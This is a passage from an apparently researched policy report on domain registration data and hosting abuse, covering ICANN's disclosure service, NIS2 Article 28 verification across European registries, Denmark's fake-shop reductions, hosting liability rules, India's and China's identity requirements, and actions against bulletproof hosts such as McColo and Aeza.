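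ICANN says that registrars approved 26% of requests and denied 55%, and that the rest were partly approved or concerned data that was already public. Domain Brief's *Warum es kein einheitliches System für Domaindaten gibt* gives 29% and 61%, but counts only the 3,337 requests that registrars had closed. The figures agree if ICANN's percentages are shares of all requests submitted, but then its remaining 19% must also include about 360 requests that were still open. Either way, registrars fully disclosed about 970 records, whereas before 2018 some investigators had looked up thousands in a day.

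The denial rate overstates how often registrars turned down a proper request. Tucows' *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)* describes the company's own system, which has received 6,640 requests since 2018, including those forwarded by ICANN. In the last four months of 2025, Tucows disclosed data in 60% of cases and denied 6%. Some of the others were abandoned because the requester did not answer when Tucows asked for more information. Tucows also complains that many people used ICANN's service by mistake, often to get help with their own domain, and that registrars had to log these requests as denied. It says 20% of the requests it had recently received were misdirected. If every registrar received the same share of misdirected requests, registrars would have approved 36% of the genuine ones and denied about half, which is still much less generous than Tucows' own record.

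Registrars' participation in ICANN's service was voluntary. Tucows left in March 2025, and ten more registrars followed in June. The service peaked at 95 registrars, which managed 60% of generic domains, and ended with 80 registrars and 46% of domains, a smaller share than at launch.

Privacy and proxy services created another gap. GNSO's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025), from a committee of ICANN's policymaking body for generic domain endings, notes that registrars have no obligation to disclose the customer behind such a service. Many requests came back marked "publicly available" because the proxy's details were public. The committee nevertheless recommended keeping the RDRS until ICANN agreed on a replacement, and the board extended it by up to two years.

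Disclosure on request is also expensive. Murphy added the service's first-year running costs to half its development costs, divided the total by the 474 requests registrars approved that year, and got $3,181 per approved request. That excludes the time registrars and requesters spent. The cost per request would fall if more people used the service, but monthly requests dropped from a peak of 290 in January 2024 to 68 in June 2025.

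Approval took a week on average in the service's early months, though the median was two days. By March 2025 the average had fallen to 3.3 days. This is quick enough for a trademark dispute or a police inquiry into a past fraud, but slow for stopping a phishing campaign that does most of its damage within hours.

ICANN has started to treat emergencies separately. In May 2026 it set a 24-hour deadline for registrars to answer urgent requests from law enforcement, for example where someone's life is in danger or a child is being exploited. The deadline is not yet in force, because registrars first need a way to tell real officers from impostors. CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems for Domain Registration Data* reports that ICANN will begin testing two existing police log-in systems in December 2026, without live requests. Registrars will still decide whether to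 release the data, even to an authenticated officer. Real emergencies may be rare. In late 2025 Tucows received four requests marked urgent, none of which met the definition, and one unmarked request that did.

A revised plan for the central system is due to reach ICANN's board by February 2027, according to ICANN's *GAC Discussion on Registration Data Issues* (2026).

### What a hidden record can still do

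Closing WHOIS ended public access to domain registration records, but registrars kept the records. The effect therefore depends on who wants to use a record and what they already know.

| Task | Public record | Record that the registrar discloses on request |
|---|---|---|
| Police want the owner of a known domain | Immediate | Usually days, if the registrar agrees |
| A researcher wants other domains with the same phone number | Searches collected records | No practical way |
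| A registrar wants a customer's other domains | Searches its own files | Searches its own files |
| An auditor wants to know whether details are true | Draws a sample | Needs registrars' cooperation |
| A stalker wants a home address | Immediate | Has to deceive the registrar |

Attribution is still possible, though slower, because it only requires requesting the registrant's name for a known domain. Linking domains to the same registrant requires searching by name or phone number, which ICANN's service does not offer. A faster or more generous disclosure service would not solve this unless it also allowed searches across many records, which would bring back part of the privacy problem.

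Piscitello recommended publishing a secure hash of each contact detail, a scrambled string that is always the same for the same input. If 50 domains showed the same hash in place of an email address, anyone could see that they shared an address without learning what it was. But anyone who already knew an email address could hash it and search for the result, so a stalker could still find which websites their victim owned, though no longer where the victim lived. Phone numbers are harder to protect this way because there are few enough that a computer can hash them all and match the results.

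## Europe's return to verified domain owners, 2022 to 2026

After the redaction of 2018, European registrars still held their customers' details, but most had checked only that an email address or phone number worked. In December 2022 the European Union adopted NIS2, a cybersecurity directive. Its Article 28 makes registries and registrars responsible for keeping correct records of domain owners, but it does not bring back the old public directory. A directive takes effect through national laws, so what customers have to prove depends on the country and the domain ending.

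### The six paragraphs of Article 28

*Article 28, Database of domain name registration data* requires governments to impose the following duties:

1. Registries and registrars must collect accurate and complete data and keep it in a dedicated database, in line with data protection law.
2. The database must include the domain name, the registration date and the registrant's name, email address and phone number. If somebody else administers the name, it must also include that person's email address and phone number.
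3. Registries and registrars must have procedures for keeping the data accurate, including verification, and must publish those procedures.
4. They must publish any data that is not personal soon after the registration.
5. They must give "legitimate access seekers" specific data on a lawful and justified request, and must answer every request within 72 hours.
6. They must cooperate so that complying does not mean collecting the same data twice.

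The fourth and fifth paragraphs keep the record but limit who can see it. If a bakery run as a limited company registers a domain, anyone can look up the company's name and phone number. If a customer registers a domain for a private blog, the public can see the registration date but not the customer's name, though the police can request it.

The 72-hour limit is only slightly shorter than the average response time of ICANN's voluntary request service had become, but registrars have to meet it, although a refusal counts as an answer. Taylor and McCarthy explain in *NIS2 Cooperation Group guidance* that a group of national experts has recommended giving reasons for each refusal and answering urgent requests within 24 hours. The group listed police and computer emergency teams as legitimate requesters and left each country to decide whether to add trademark owners. Like ICANN's service, Article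 28 offers no search across many records, so it helps much more with attribution than with linking.

The third paragraph is the vaguest. SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl ending, points out in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off* that it does not specify who must verify the data, which details to verify or how. The expert group's non-binding advice was to test contact details for every new registration but check identity only where the risk looks medium or high.

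### Twenty-seven national laws

Moynihan, in *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2*, followed the national laws up to December 2024 using the DNS Research Federation's tracker. Only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania had met the October 2024 deadline, and the European Commission opened proceedings against the other 23 countries. Hungary and Latvia had passed cybersecurity laws that left out Article 28. Others went further than Article 28 required. Croatia told registrars to keep data for 25 years after a customer's right to a name ends, and the Czech draft set fines of about $2 million per offence. By March 2026 roughly 20 countries had finished transposing NIS2, but no authority had publicly fined anyone under it, according to the trade publication webhosting.today (2026).

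Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025, according to Rickert's *NIS2*. DENIC, the registry for .de, began checking owners' records in April 2026. Austria's law followed on 1 October 2026. Domain endings differ mainly in who is checked and whether the name works during the check.

| Ending | Who has to prove something | When |
|---|---|---|
| .dk (Denmark) | Residents, with the national electronic ID; people abroad if they look risky | High-risk foreign customers before the name works |
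| .pt (Portugal) | Every new contact, for email address and phone number only | Before registration |
| .de (Germany) | Owners whose records look wrong | High-risk names go offline at once; others after about 29 days without proof |
| .at (Austria) | Owners whose records look wrong | Names go offline after 21 days without proof |
| .nl (Netherlands) | Owners under suspicion | After registration |
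| .com | Every new registrant, usually by answering an email | Up to 15 days after registration |

Even the German check does not have to involve an identity document. DENIC's *Domain holder verification* lists passports and video calls as accepted methods, but also payment records and confirmation by post or email. A code sent by post proves only that the customer can receive mail at that address. Each provider chooses which methods to support.

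SIDN feared that such differences would drive business to the countries with the laxest rules. It gave the example of a Belgian registrar selling a .nl name to a French customer in Spain. If Belgian law applied and were stricter than Dutch law, the Belgian registrar would have higher costs and lose customers to Dutch competitors. The countries with the cheapest and easiest registration would gain revenue, but also more customers with dubious motives. Moynihan likewise expects that uneven rules could lead companies, including those outside the EU that sell to Europeans, to shop around.

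SIDN's solution was to apply the law of the registry's home country. A registrar could move anywhere in Europe and still have to meet Danish requirements for a .dk name. This would protect national endings reasonably well, but it would not stop a buyer from choosing .com. In March 2026 the registrars GoDaddy, Hostinger and Namecheap had made no product changes specifically for NIS2, according to webhosting.today. Buyers can therefore shop around easily, though nobody seems to have measured how much of this the directive has caused.

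### Denmark's fake shops

The best evidence that verification reduces abuse comes from Denmark and predates the directive. DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk, already had a legal duty to check its customers' identities. In November 2017 it commissioned a study because it was worried about sites that looked like ordinary web shops but sold counterfeit goods. The study found 3,075 suspected fake shops, or 6.73% of all active .dk web shops.

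DIFO then tightened its checks, as its *Increase trust* (2018) describes. Danish customers had to use NemID, the national electronic ID at the time, so a fraudster could no longer register a name with a Dane's copied details. DIFO gave foreign customers a risk score, based partly on international spam data and on what it had learned from more than 2,000 domains seized by court order. Customers with no sign of risk did not have to document anything, low-risk customers could use the name at once but had to document their identity within 30 days, and high-risk customers had to do so before the name worked. DIFO also checked existing customers and deleted the domain names of those who did not reply or sent unsatisfactory papers.

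By the end of March 2018, the number of suspected fake shops had fallen 85% to 475, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. DIFO tightened the checks on foreign customers again, and the number fell to about 50, or 0.12% of .dk shops, according to its *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

These effects are large, and the checks very probably caused most of the fall. It came in two stages, each after DIFO had tightened the checks. By June 2018, DIFO had also removed 3,816 names for lack of identity papers, more than enough to account for all the shops that disappeared. The result is easier to interpret than China's, where a steep price rise coincided with the new .cn rules.

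Courts were also seizing .dk names during this period. Police would request an order and then become the registrant. DIFO's presentation gives a figure of 3,124 "before seizures", 49 more than the November count. If those 49 were fake shops that the courts had just seized, seizures contributed little to the later fall. That reading is uncertain, and DIFO did not separate the effects of the two measures.

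Almost none of the fraudsters seem to have tried to pass the check. DIFO's presentation mentions only four cases in which it rejected submitted documents, so nearly all the other customers apparently never answered. That makes sense if a fraudster can replace a deleted name elsewhere for a few dollars. Denmark's success is therefore weak evidence of how well the check would withstand forged or stolen documents.

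Some honest customers may also have lost their domain names. DIFO deleted 741 more names than the number of fake shops it had counted in November. Some of the extra names may have belonged to newer fake shops, and others to people who overlooked an email or did not want to send a passport. DIFO's figures do not show how many belonged to each group.

All the counts come from an analyst working for DIFO, so an independent count would be useful. Verbraucherzentrale, a German consumer organisation, compared six European registries and concluded that Denmark made it hardest to register a name for a fake shop. But it relied on DIFO's figures for the effect, and mistakenly described the 6.7% as a share of all Danish websites rather than of web shops.

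### Where the shops went

Danish shoppers can buy from a .com site as easily as from a .dk one, so the fall under .dk does not show that fewer shoppers were cheated. DIFO's chief executive, Jakob Bring Truelsen, did not expect criminals to give up. He compared fighting them to a fairground game in which another crocodile always appears, and said they quickly find a new way to do business.

Fake shops had plenty of addresses outside .dk. In October 2019 e-mærket, a Danish label for trustworthy online shops, reported 150,000 domains connected to fake shops, according to a press release carried in Finextra's *Danske Bank acts to halt card payments at fake webshops*. The 3,075 shops that DIFO counted in 2017 would be about 2% of those. The two counts used different methods and dates, but they suggest that .dk had never held more than a small part of the problem. The release also said that 14%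 of Danish consumers had come across a fake shop. Danske Bank responded by blocking card payments to such shops, which works whatever the domain ending.

Danish-sounding shops run from abroad have also used both .com and .dk addresses. The Local reports a warning from the consumer ombudsman about "dubious webshops", with examples including HenrikPetersen.com and Aikokbh.dk. A shop can be dubious without selling counterfeits or hiding its owner, so the .dk example does not show that anyone got past the identity check.

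Pushing fraudsters to other domains may still have helped Danes a little. If Danes trust a .dk address more than a foreign one, a fraudster who has to use .com will presumably attract fewer of them. Comparing losses to fake shops in Denmark and Sweden, before and after the check, would test this better than counting fake shops under .dk alone.

### Checking only suspicious customers

Germany and Austria have adopted the Danish idea of a risk score without requiring an electronic ID from their residents. DENIC's *Processes, Checks and Risk Assessment* describes three levels of risk. A low-risk name works normally, a suspicious one stays online while the owner has time to provide proof, and a high-risk one stays offline until the provider has verified the owner.

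The German check looks mainly at whether an address is plausible, complete and consistent, as DENIC board member Thomas Keller explains in a September 2026 interview with Domain Brief, *Mit ersten Löschungen rechnen wir ab Anfang Oktober*. Like ICANN's address checks, the German check should catch an invented street but may well miss a real address that belongs to someone else. Providers can supply other warning signs. Hetzner, a German hosting company that also sells domains, lists bulk registrations, suspected phishing and trademark complaints among the possible triggers for verification in *Domain owner verification* (2026).

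By the time of the interview, DENIC had taken about 36,000 of more than 18 million .de names offline, or 0.2%, and deleted none. The owners of these names had failed to provide proof, but some had probably just moved house, so the figure isn't a count of fraudsters. Keller didn't quantify the effect on abuse.

In Austria, the current criteria would select about 10% of new registrations for checks, according to Domain Brief's *Nach den derzeitigen Kriterien würden wir etwa zehn Prozent überprüfen*. If 100 of 10,000 new names were malicious and the criteria selected 1,000 names, including 60 of the malicious ones, the registry would ask 940 honest customers for papers and miss 40 malicious names. Checking 1,000 names is much less work than checking all 10,000, but the approach depends on fraudsters not learning what makes a record look suspicious.

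Robert Schischka, who runs the Austrian registry nic.at, told Domain Brief that he thought the rules were of only limited value in averting threats. He has an interest in keeping nic.at's costs down, but he also heads Austria's computer emergency response team, so his doubts deserve more weight than an ordinary complaint about paperwork.

Timing is one good reason for such doubts. According to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*, owners have 14 days to provide proof and another seven before the registry takes the name offline. A suspicious .de name can keep working for about 29 days. Either period is long enough for a phishing campaign, so a fraudster can ignore the request and abandon the name. Fake shops probably need longer to attract customers, which may be one reason the Danish checks worked so well against them.

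SIDN waits for evidence of a problem before it verifies an owner. In 2025 it handled about 5,000 reports of possible fake shops under .nl, according to *5,000 reports about fake .nl webshops in 2025*. Reports from the security company Netcraft led to the removal of 333 names, which had been active for 56 hours on average. SIDN attributes the delay partly to taking care not to remove legitimate sites. Nearly all honest customers avoid verification when checks follow complaints, but this approach cannot protect a fake shop's first victims.

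Denmark now combines the two approaches. In 2025 its registry, now called Punktum dk, contacted 953 registrants whose domain names were being misused, and ran a full identity check on those it had not already approved. Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain* reports that the abuse usually stopped soon after the registry contacted the registrant and the hosting company or registrar. Some of these registrants had presumably been hacked, which verifying their identity in advance would not have prevented.

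### What the checks cost

There is no reliable figure for the cost of verifying a domain owner under Article 28 of NIS2. The European Commission estimated that newly covered companies would need to spend up to 22% more on information security in the first years, but that estimate covers everything the directive requires, such as reporting incidents.

Registrars have complained most about having to do the same work in different ways. Openprovider, a Dutch company that supplies resellers, warned them that the new requirements "may break your existing code", according to webhosting.today. A business with domain names under several European endings may have to prove its details repeatedly, by different methods. For example, IP Twins' *NIS2 for Domain Name Managers* (2026) reports that Croatia requires a signed and stamped declaration. But IP Twins, which as a registrar has good reason to object,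 considers the German, Portuguese and Croatian procedures generally reasonable.

Part of the expense comes from governments. European registries want to check companies against official business registers, but these often charge for access and offer no automatic connection. CENTR, the registries' association, asked for free access in October 2026, according to Domain Brief's *CENTR verlangt freien Zugang zu Handelsregistern und Domain-Löschungen nur als letztes Mittel*. CENTR also complained that registrars based outside the EU could not use the planned European digital identity wallet to verify customers.

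Resellers make the German deadlines harder to meet. A small firm may have bought its .de name from a web designer, who bought it from a hosting company, which deals with DENIC. The request for proof and the firm's documents both have to pass through this chain. If nothing has happened after about 24 days, DENIC emails the owner directly and allows five more days. It cannot extend the deadline even in an emergency. If the firm misses the deadline, the name goes offline and the firm loses its email as well as its website. After 83 more days, DENIC ends the contract.

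Fraudsters have also imitated the verification emails, and DENIC warned in August 2026 about fake ones sent in its name. Keller said that criminals had posed as registries for years and would use any occasion that made an email believable. The checks did not create this kind of fraud, but they gave millions of domain owners a reason to expect such a message.

### IONOS publishes business customers' details

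The duty to publish has affected some customers who did not have to prove their identity. DENIC's look-up service has displayed companies' addresses, email addresses and phone numbers since 28 January 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*. The large German registrar IONOS went further and stopped its privacy service for every domain ending it sells. According to its *Changes to domain privacy WHOIS privacy through NIS2*, it has had to publish the contact details of companies and other organisations since 6 March 2026. IONOS still hides those of private individuals.

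Sole traders are hard to place in either group, because their business address is often their home. IONOS treats anyone who has filled in the "Company" field as an organisation, and it urged sole traders to clear the field if they wanted to keep their details private. Denmark's registry publishes companies' email addresses but exempts sole traders.

The IONOS solution protects honest traders who read the notice in time. But it also makes publication depend on how customers describe themselves, so a dishonest business can stay out of the public record by registering as a private person. Employees can also lose some privacy, because an email address with somebody's name in it would now become public. nic.at therefore advises companies to give a general address such as office@example.at.

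### Identity checks at Hetzner

Hetzner also asks some server customers for identification. According to the trade site webhosting.today, the company brought in iDenfy, a Lithuanian identity-checking firm, as part of the industry's response to the NIS2 directive. The Paypers' *Hetzner teams up with iDenfy to optimise identity verification at onboarding* describes the change as replacing manual sign-up with an automated process.

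Hetzner's pages describe two separate checks. The company verifies the owners of .de names because DENIC and German law require it. Its *Fraud prevention FAQ* (2024) says the check on new accounts and orders is meant to protect its systems and customers, and does not mention NIS2. Hetzner looks closely at large or expensive first orders, and asks people not to sign up through a VPN, which hides a user's location, or with a free email address if they can avoid it. These requests inconvenience people who use VPNs or free email for ordinary privacy.

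When Hetzner asks customers for verification, they can send a copy of an identity document or prepay with their own credit card. The card option lets honest customers avoid handing over a passport, but a thief with a stolen card might pass the check. Article 28 requires neither check for a customer who rents a server without registering a domain.

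## Hosting providers' duties over abusive customers, 1998 to 2026

Most countries let hosting companies rent out servers without learning who their customers are, and expect them to act only when somebody reports abuse. A host can become liable for a customer's illegal material if it ignores a proper complaint. Hetzner checks the identity of some of its server customers by choice.

### A copyright complaint in the United States

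The model for this approach is Section 512 of the US Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, which Congress added in 1998. It protects a host from paying damages when customers infringe copyright. In exchange, as the US Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains, the host has to cooperate with copyright owners and remove infringing material quickly. Suppose a photographer finds her pictures on a stranger's website. The complaint then goes as follows:

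1. She looks up the agent whom the host has named to receive complaints.
2. She sends a signed notice that identifies the pictures, their location on the site and her contact details. She states that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised and, under penalty of perjury, that she may act for the copyright owner.
3. The host removes the pictures "expeditiously", which the law does not define in hours or days, and tells the customer.
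4. If the customer thinks this was a mistake, they can swear to that in a counter-notice. They must give their name, address and phone number and accept the authority of a US federal court.
5. The host forwards the counter-notice to the photographer and restores the pictures after 10 to 14 business days, unless she has gone to court by then.

The customer therefore has to give a name only to contest the complaint. The photographer can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the host to identify the customer. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order, but the host only has to hand over the information it has, which may be an invented name the customer gave when signing up.

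A host must also have a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The law and economics research group ICLE complains that courts have interpreted this requirement loosely. Even if courts interpreted it strictly, it would not be very effective at a host that doesn't verify identities, because a terminated customer can return under another name.

Hosts have good reason to remove material even when a complaint looks weak. *Does a DMCA takedown mean the material taken down was infringing?*, a guide to the law, explains that a host which follows the procedure avoids the risk of damages whether or not it would have been liable. A mistaken takedown harms the customer, whose lawful page may stay offline for at least two weeks after a counter-notice. The complainant has to pay for the damage only if they knowingly lied.

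### The same complaint under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) extends the approach to every kind of illegal content. If a bank finds a phishing page that copies its log-in screen, it sends the host the page's exact address, an explanation of why the page is illegal, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The host confirms receipt, makes a decision and tells the bank how to challenge it. The Act requires a "timely" decision but sets no deadline.

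A host counts as knowing about illegal content if a careful company could tell from the notice that the content is illegal, without a detailed legal examination. A fake log-in page easily meets this test, but a disputed libel claim often won't. Once the host has this knowledge, it risks liability if it leaves the content online.

The customer gets more protection than under American copyright law, because the host must give reasons for a removal and explain how to object. Online platforms, which show their users' material to the public, have two further duties that ordinary hosting companies do not. They must suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal content and complainants who frequently send obviously unfounded notices.

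The act allows a host to know very little about its customers. A host has to send a customer its reasons only if it has the customer's electronic contact details. Disclosure orders under the act can cover only information that the host already collected to provide its service. Governments may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor customers or search for illegal activity. If police traced an attack to a European server, the host might have only a false name for the customer and still have complied fully with the act.

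### Registrars after April 2024

Registrars of generic domain names have a similar duty under their contract with ICANN. The old wording required them to take "reasonable and prompt steps" to investigate reports of abuse and respond appropriately. Murphy's *Registries and registrars vote 'Yes' to new DNS abuse rules* (2023) called this requirement "barely enforceable". According to CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023), many registrars took it to mean they could acknowledge a report without acting on it.

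Registries and registrars themselves began negotiations for a stricter rule in December 2022. The rule took effect on 5 April 2024, according to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2024). A registrar with "actionable evidence" that a customer is using a domain for DNS abuse must now act promptly to stop or disrupt the abuse, according to ICANN's notice to registrars (2024). The contract defines DNS abuse as malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of these, according to Com Laude's *Global Amendment to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement (RAA)* (2024).

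The definition leaves out a good deal of fraud. A shop that sells counterfeit shoes under its own name is not obviously doing any of these things, so the new duty might not have covered most of Denmark's fake shops. The duty also applies to one domain at a time, so a registrar with evidence against one name does not have to search for others that the same customer bought. The suspicious .loan names that Interisle linked together were still working 17 months after the change.

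*DNS Abuse Mitigation*, from ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, reports that the committee's public safety specialists consider prices and registration policies, including identity verification, key factors in abuse. The 2024 amendments changed neither prices nor registration policies. CircleID's *Attacking DNS Abuse* calls the amendments a step in the right direction but argues that ICANN should adopt the stricter European guidance on NIS2 worldwide.

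### Why the EU identifies traders but not hosting customers

The Digital Services Act does contain a full identity rule, but only for online marketplaces. Before a business can sell to consumers through a marketplace, it must supply:

- its name, address, phone number and email address
- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic ID
- its payment account details
- its trade register number, if it has one
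- a promise to sell only products that comply with EU law.

The marketplace has to make "best efforts" to check these details, using free official databases or documents from the trader, and must suspend traders who don't correct errors. Buyers can see the contact details and register number, but not the identity document or bank account. The marketplace deletes the file six months after the contract ends. Small marketplaces are exempt.

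While the EU was negotiating the act, brand owners and copyright industries campaigned for a "know your business customer" duty that would cover all intermediaries, including hosts and registrars. Their best argument was that someone who cannot pass a marketplace's check can rent a server and open a counterfeit shop there instead. EU law had required online businesses to publish their names and addresses since 2000, but dishonest ones ignored the rule, and hosts were well placed to enforce it. Supporters added that the duty would not affect private individuals, because it would apply only to business customers.

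Opponents in the internet industry and digital rights groups worried about the cost to small companies and the loss of anonymity. A marketplace knows that its traders are selling something because it displays their goods, but a host may not know what a customer does with a rented machine. The host would have to trust customers who said they were private individuals, inspect their activity, or identify everybody. Identifying everybody would expose people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as the organisers of a forum for abuse victims. IONOS later had the same difficulty with domain owners.

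The EU limited the duty to marketplaces. That is defensible, because a buyer who has paid for faulty goods needs to know whom to sue, while most people who visit a website have no contract with its owner. But the duty doesn't cover fraudulent shops on rented servers. NIS2 only partly fills this gap, because it requires identification of the domain name holder, who may not be the person renting the server.

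### India requires names and purposes

On 28 April 2022, India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies, virtual private network (VPN) services and sellers of virtual private servers (shares of a physical machine) to identify their customers. They must register "validated" customer names and keep the records for at least five years after a customer leaves, ten times as long as a European marketplace keeps a trader's file (CERT-In, 2022). Other required details include a validated address and phone number, the purpose of hiring the service, the customer's ownership pattern, the period of hire and the internet addresses allotted (Internet Society, 2022).

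The last two items help trace an attack to a customer because hosts reuse internet addresses. Suppose an attack came from an address on 3 March, and the host had rented that address to one customer until 1 March and to another from 2 March. Without the dates, police might question the wrong person. The stated purpose is less useful because an attacker will not admit to planning an attack. However, a host could cite a false answer to justify closing the account.

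Companies that disobey face a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), up to a year in prison for those responsible, or both, according to Inc42's *What Do India's New VPN Guidelines Mean For VPN Service Providers*. But the directions did not explain how to validate a name. *Analyzing the new CERT-In directions*, by the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, also found it unclear whether they covered providers outside India. Companies asked for more time to build a validation system, according to a government statement reproduced by Legality Simplified (2022). In June CERT-In (2022) postponed the validation requirement and gave smaller businesses until 25 September to comply with all the directions.

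The US digital rights group EFF objected that India was making companies store everyone's details in case somebody later became a suspect, and that the country lacked a strong data protection law. VPN companies, which route customers' traffic through their own servers, also had a commercial objection, because many promise to keep no records of what customers do. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN announced in June 2022 that they would remove their servers from India. Indians could still connect to the companies' servers in other countries, and ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian internet addresses from machines in Singapore and the UK.

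Those companies responded to the rule by moving their servers out of reach of Indian police, and they kept the service running. Nobody seems to have compared attacks from Indian servers before and after the directions in a published study, so the directions' effect on crime is unknown.

### China's website filing

Since 2005, anyone who wants to run a website on a server in mainland China has had to file their identity details with the government. They usually file through the hosting company, which is not allowed to connect the site until the filing is complete. Individuals give identity card details and companies give their business licence. The site then displays its filing number.

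The filing covers websites, not servers. Someone who uses a server to send commands to a botnet needs no public website and so has nothing to file, though other Chinese rules require real names for many network services. A website owner can avoid filing by renting a server in Hong Kong or abroad, but mainland visitors will then have slower connections.

No published study appears to measure whether the filing system reduced phishing or hacking. Such a study would be difficult to interpret, because the same records help the government control what people publish. Fewer sites on mainland servers might mean that fraudsters or critics of the government had left.

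### Hosts that protect their customers

Complaints work only if the host would rather lose a customer than get into trouble. Bulletproof hosts make their money from customers whom other hosts would remove. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes bulletproof hosts that still answer some complaints and police requests so that they can plausibly deny helping criminals. CISA notes that some require burdensome paperwork from police before removing anything.

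Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, told users of a criminal forum that they could use its servers for "all illegal/black hat activities" except child content and terrorism, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). In March 2026 it offered a protection plan for customers who had attracted police interest, under which it would move the customer's server to an apparently unconnected shell company and switch it back on.

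The department says that Virtualine also broke its own rule about child content. From January 2026, police in Germany, Canada and Australia, an American child protection centre and a victim's lawyer notified the company of sexual images of minors on one customer's server. Virtualine kept the customer and helped it build a second site, which was still online when US authorities seized the domain virtualine.net that October. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports that the company received almost a fifth of the illicit payments that researchers tracked during the year.

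An identity rule would be no more effective against a bulletproof host. The host could record false names or keep no records at all, and it would refuse to hand over any it had. The law can reach it more easily as a customer of other companies, because it needs internet connections and often leases its servers. Among other checks, CISA advises providers to have such customers send them a code instead of receiving one, because bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and email addresses that can receive messages but not send them.

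CISA also suggests that providers agree on a code of conduct and write it into their contracts with one another. They could block a host's malicious addresses for 90 days, ask for confirmation that it had removed the customers responsible, and block the addresses again if it had not. This would put pressure on the host without requiring anyone to know who its customers are.

### McColo, November 2008

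The best measurement of what suppliers can achieve comes from McColo, a Californian hosting company. Its customers included fake pharmacies, distributors of child sexual abuse images, and the controllers of several large botnets. Complaints had achieved nothing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) recounts that the *Washington Post* then showed its findings to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both withdrew service, and McColo went offline on 11 November 2008.

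Spam fell worldwide at once. Botnet owners had used McColo's servers to send instructions to hijacked computers, which stopped sending spam when the instructions stopped. Clayton checked this against seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam there dropped sharply, but ordinary email stayed fairly steady. Some customers used a filter that rejected messages to nonexistent addresses. The filter had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days, but afterwards it stopped only about 50,000.

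Google (2009) reported that spam fell by 70%, but that by January its volume had grown by 156% since November. If Google measured this growth from the low point, spam had risen from 30% of its old level to about 77%. It had recovered completely by the second half of March, according to a later post by Google (2009), so the benefit lasted about four months.

After McColo was cut off, spam fell so suddenly and in so many places that a coincidence is very unlikely. This is unusually clear evidence that cutting off one host can stop a large amount of abuse without anyone identifying its customers. But the hijacked computers were still infected, and their controllers needed only new servers to use them again.

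Later disconnections had shorter effects. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered within a month after the host 3FN went offline in 2009, and within two days after Real Host did. Botnet owners may have learned to keep spare servers at other hosts. Google says anti-spam groups responded by trying to take botnets offline rather than hosts.

### Sanctions in 2025 and 2026

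In 2025 governments began imposing financial sanctions on bulletproof hosts. The United States sanctioned ZServers in February and Aeza Group, a company in St Petersburg, in July. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Aeza's customers included a ransomware group, sellers of password-stealing software and an online drug market. In November the US, the UK and Australia sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land. A British police director predicted in the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) that these sanctions would make it harder for criminals to plan and profit from their schemes.

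Sanctions also give legitimate providers a reason to learn who their customers are. US companies generally may not do business with a sanctioned host, or with any company at least half owned by sanctioned people. The Treasury can fine a company for doing so unknowingly. A data center that rents machines to an unfamiliar foreign firm would therefore be wise to look for the firm's beneficial owner, although neither American copyright law nor the Digital Services Act requires hosts to do this.

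Hosts have evaded sanctions by changing their names. Officials accused Aeza of moving its equipment to front companies such as Hypercore, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*. In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned the owners of Stark Industries, a host linked to Russian cyberattacks. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) quotes Recorded Future's conclusion that the sanctions were "largely ineffective" because Stark's services soon returned under new branding.

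Dutch investigators did more damage a year later, in May 2026, when they seized 800 servers and arrested the owners of two hosting companies that had taken over Stark's infrastructure, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports. The investigators suspect the companies of renting servers to businesses controlled by sanctioned people. One of the two men denied wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*.

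American authorities widened their campaign that July by sanctioning First VPN, which had come up in almost every recent Europol cybercrime investigation, according to CyberScoop (2026). Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reports that a court in Ohio also unsealed charges against three Russians and their hosting services over attacks that had cost victims more than $62 million.

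Raids on hosts can harm customers who are not under suspicion, since many may share one machine. In October 2026 Dutch police seized a server from the Italian provider Autistici/Inventati at the United States' request. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request* says the case raised questions about terrorism sanctions and about how exposed European providers are to American legal measures.

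### Acting on complaints or checking at sign-up

A duty to act on complaints and a duty to check customers at sign-up fail in different ways.

| | Acting on complaints | Checking at sign-up |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest point at which it can stop abuse | After somebody notices and reports it | Before the service starts, if the check comes first |
| Honest customers it harms | Those whom somebody wrongly accuses | Those who cannot prove their identity |
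| People who give up personal data | Mainly complainants and customers who object | Every customer |
| How an offender gets round it | Opens another account | Uses a stolen identity or a stand-in |

In principle, a sign-up check can stop an abusive customer before anyone is harmed, while complaints come too late for the first victims, as with the fake shops under .nl. But the check loses this advantage if the host may finish it two weeks after the sale, and a person who passes it can start an attack the same day.

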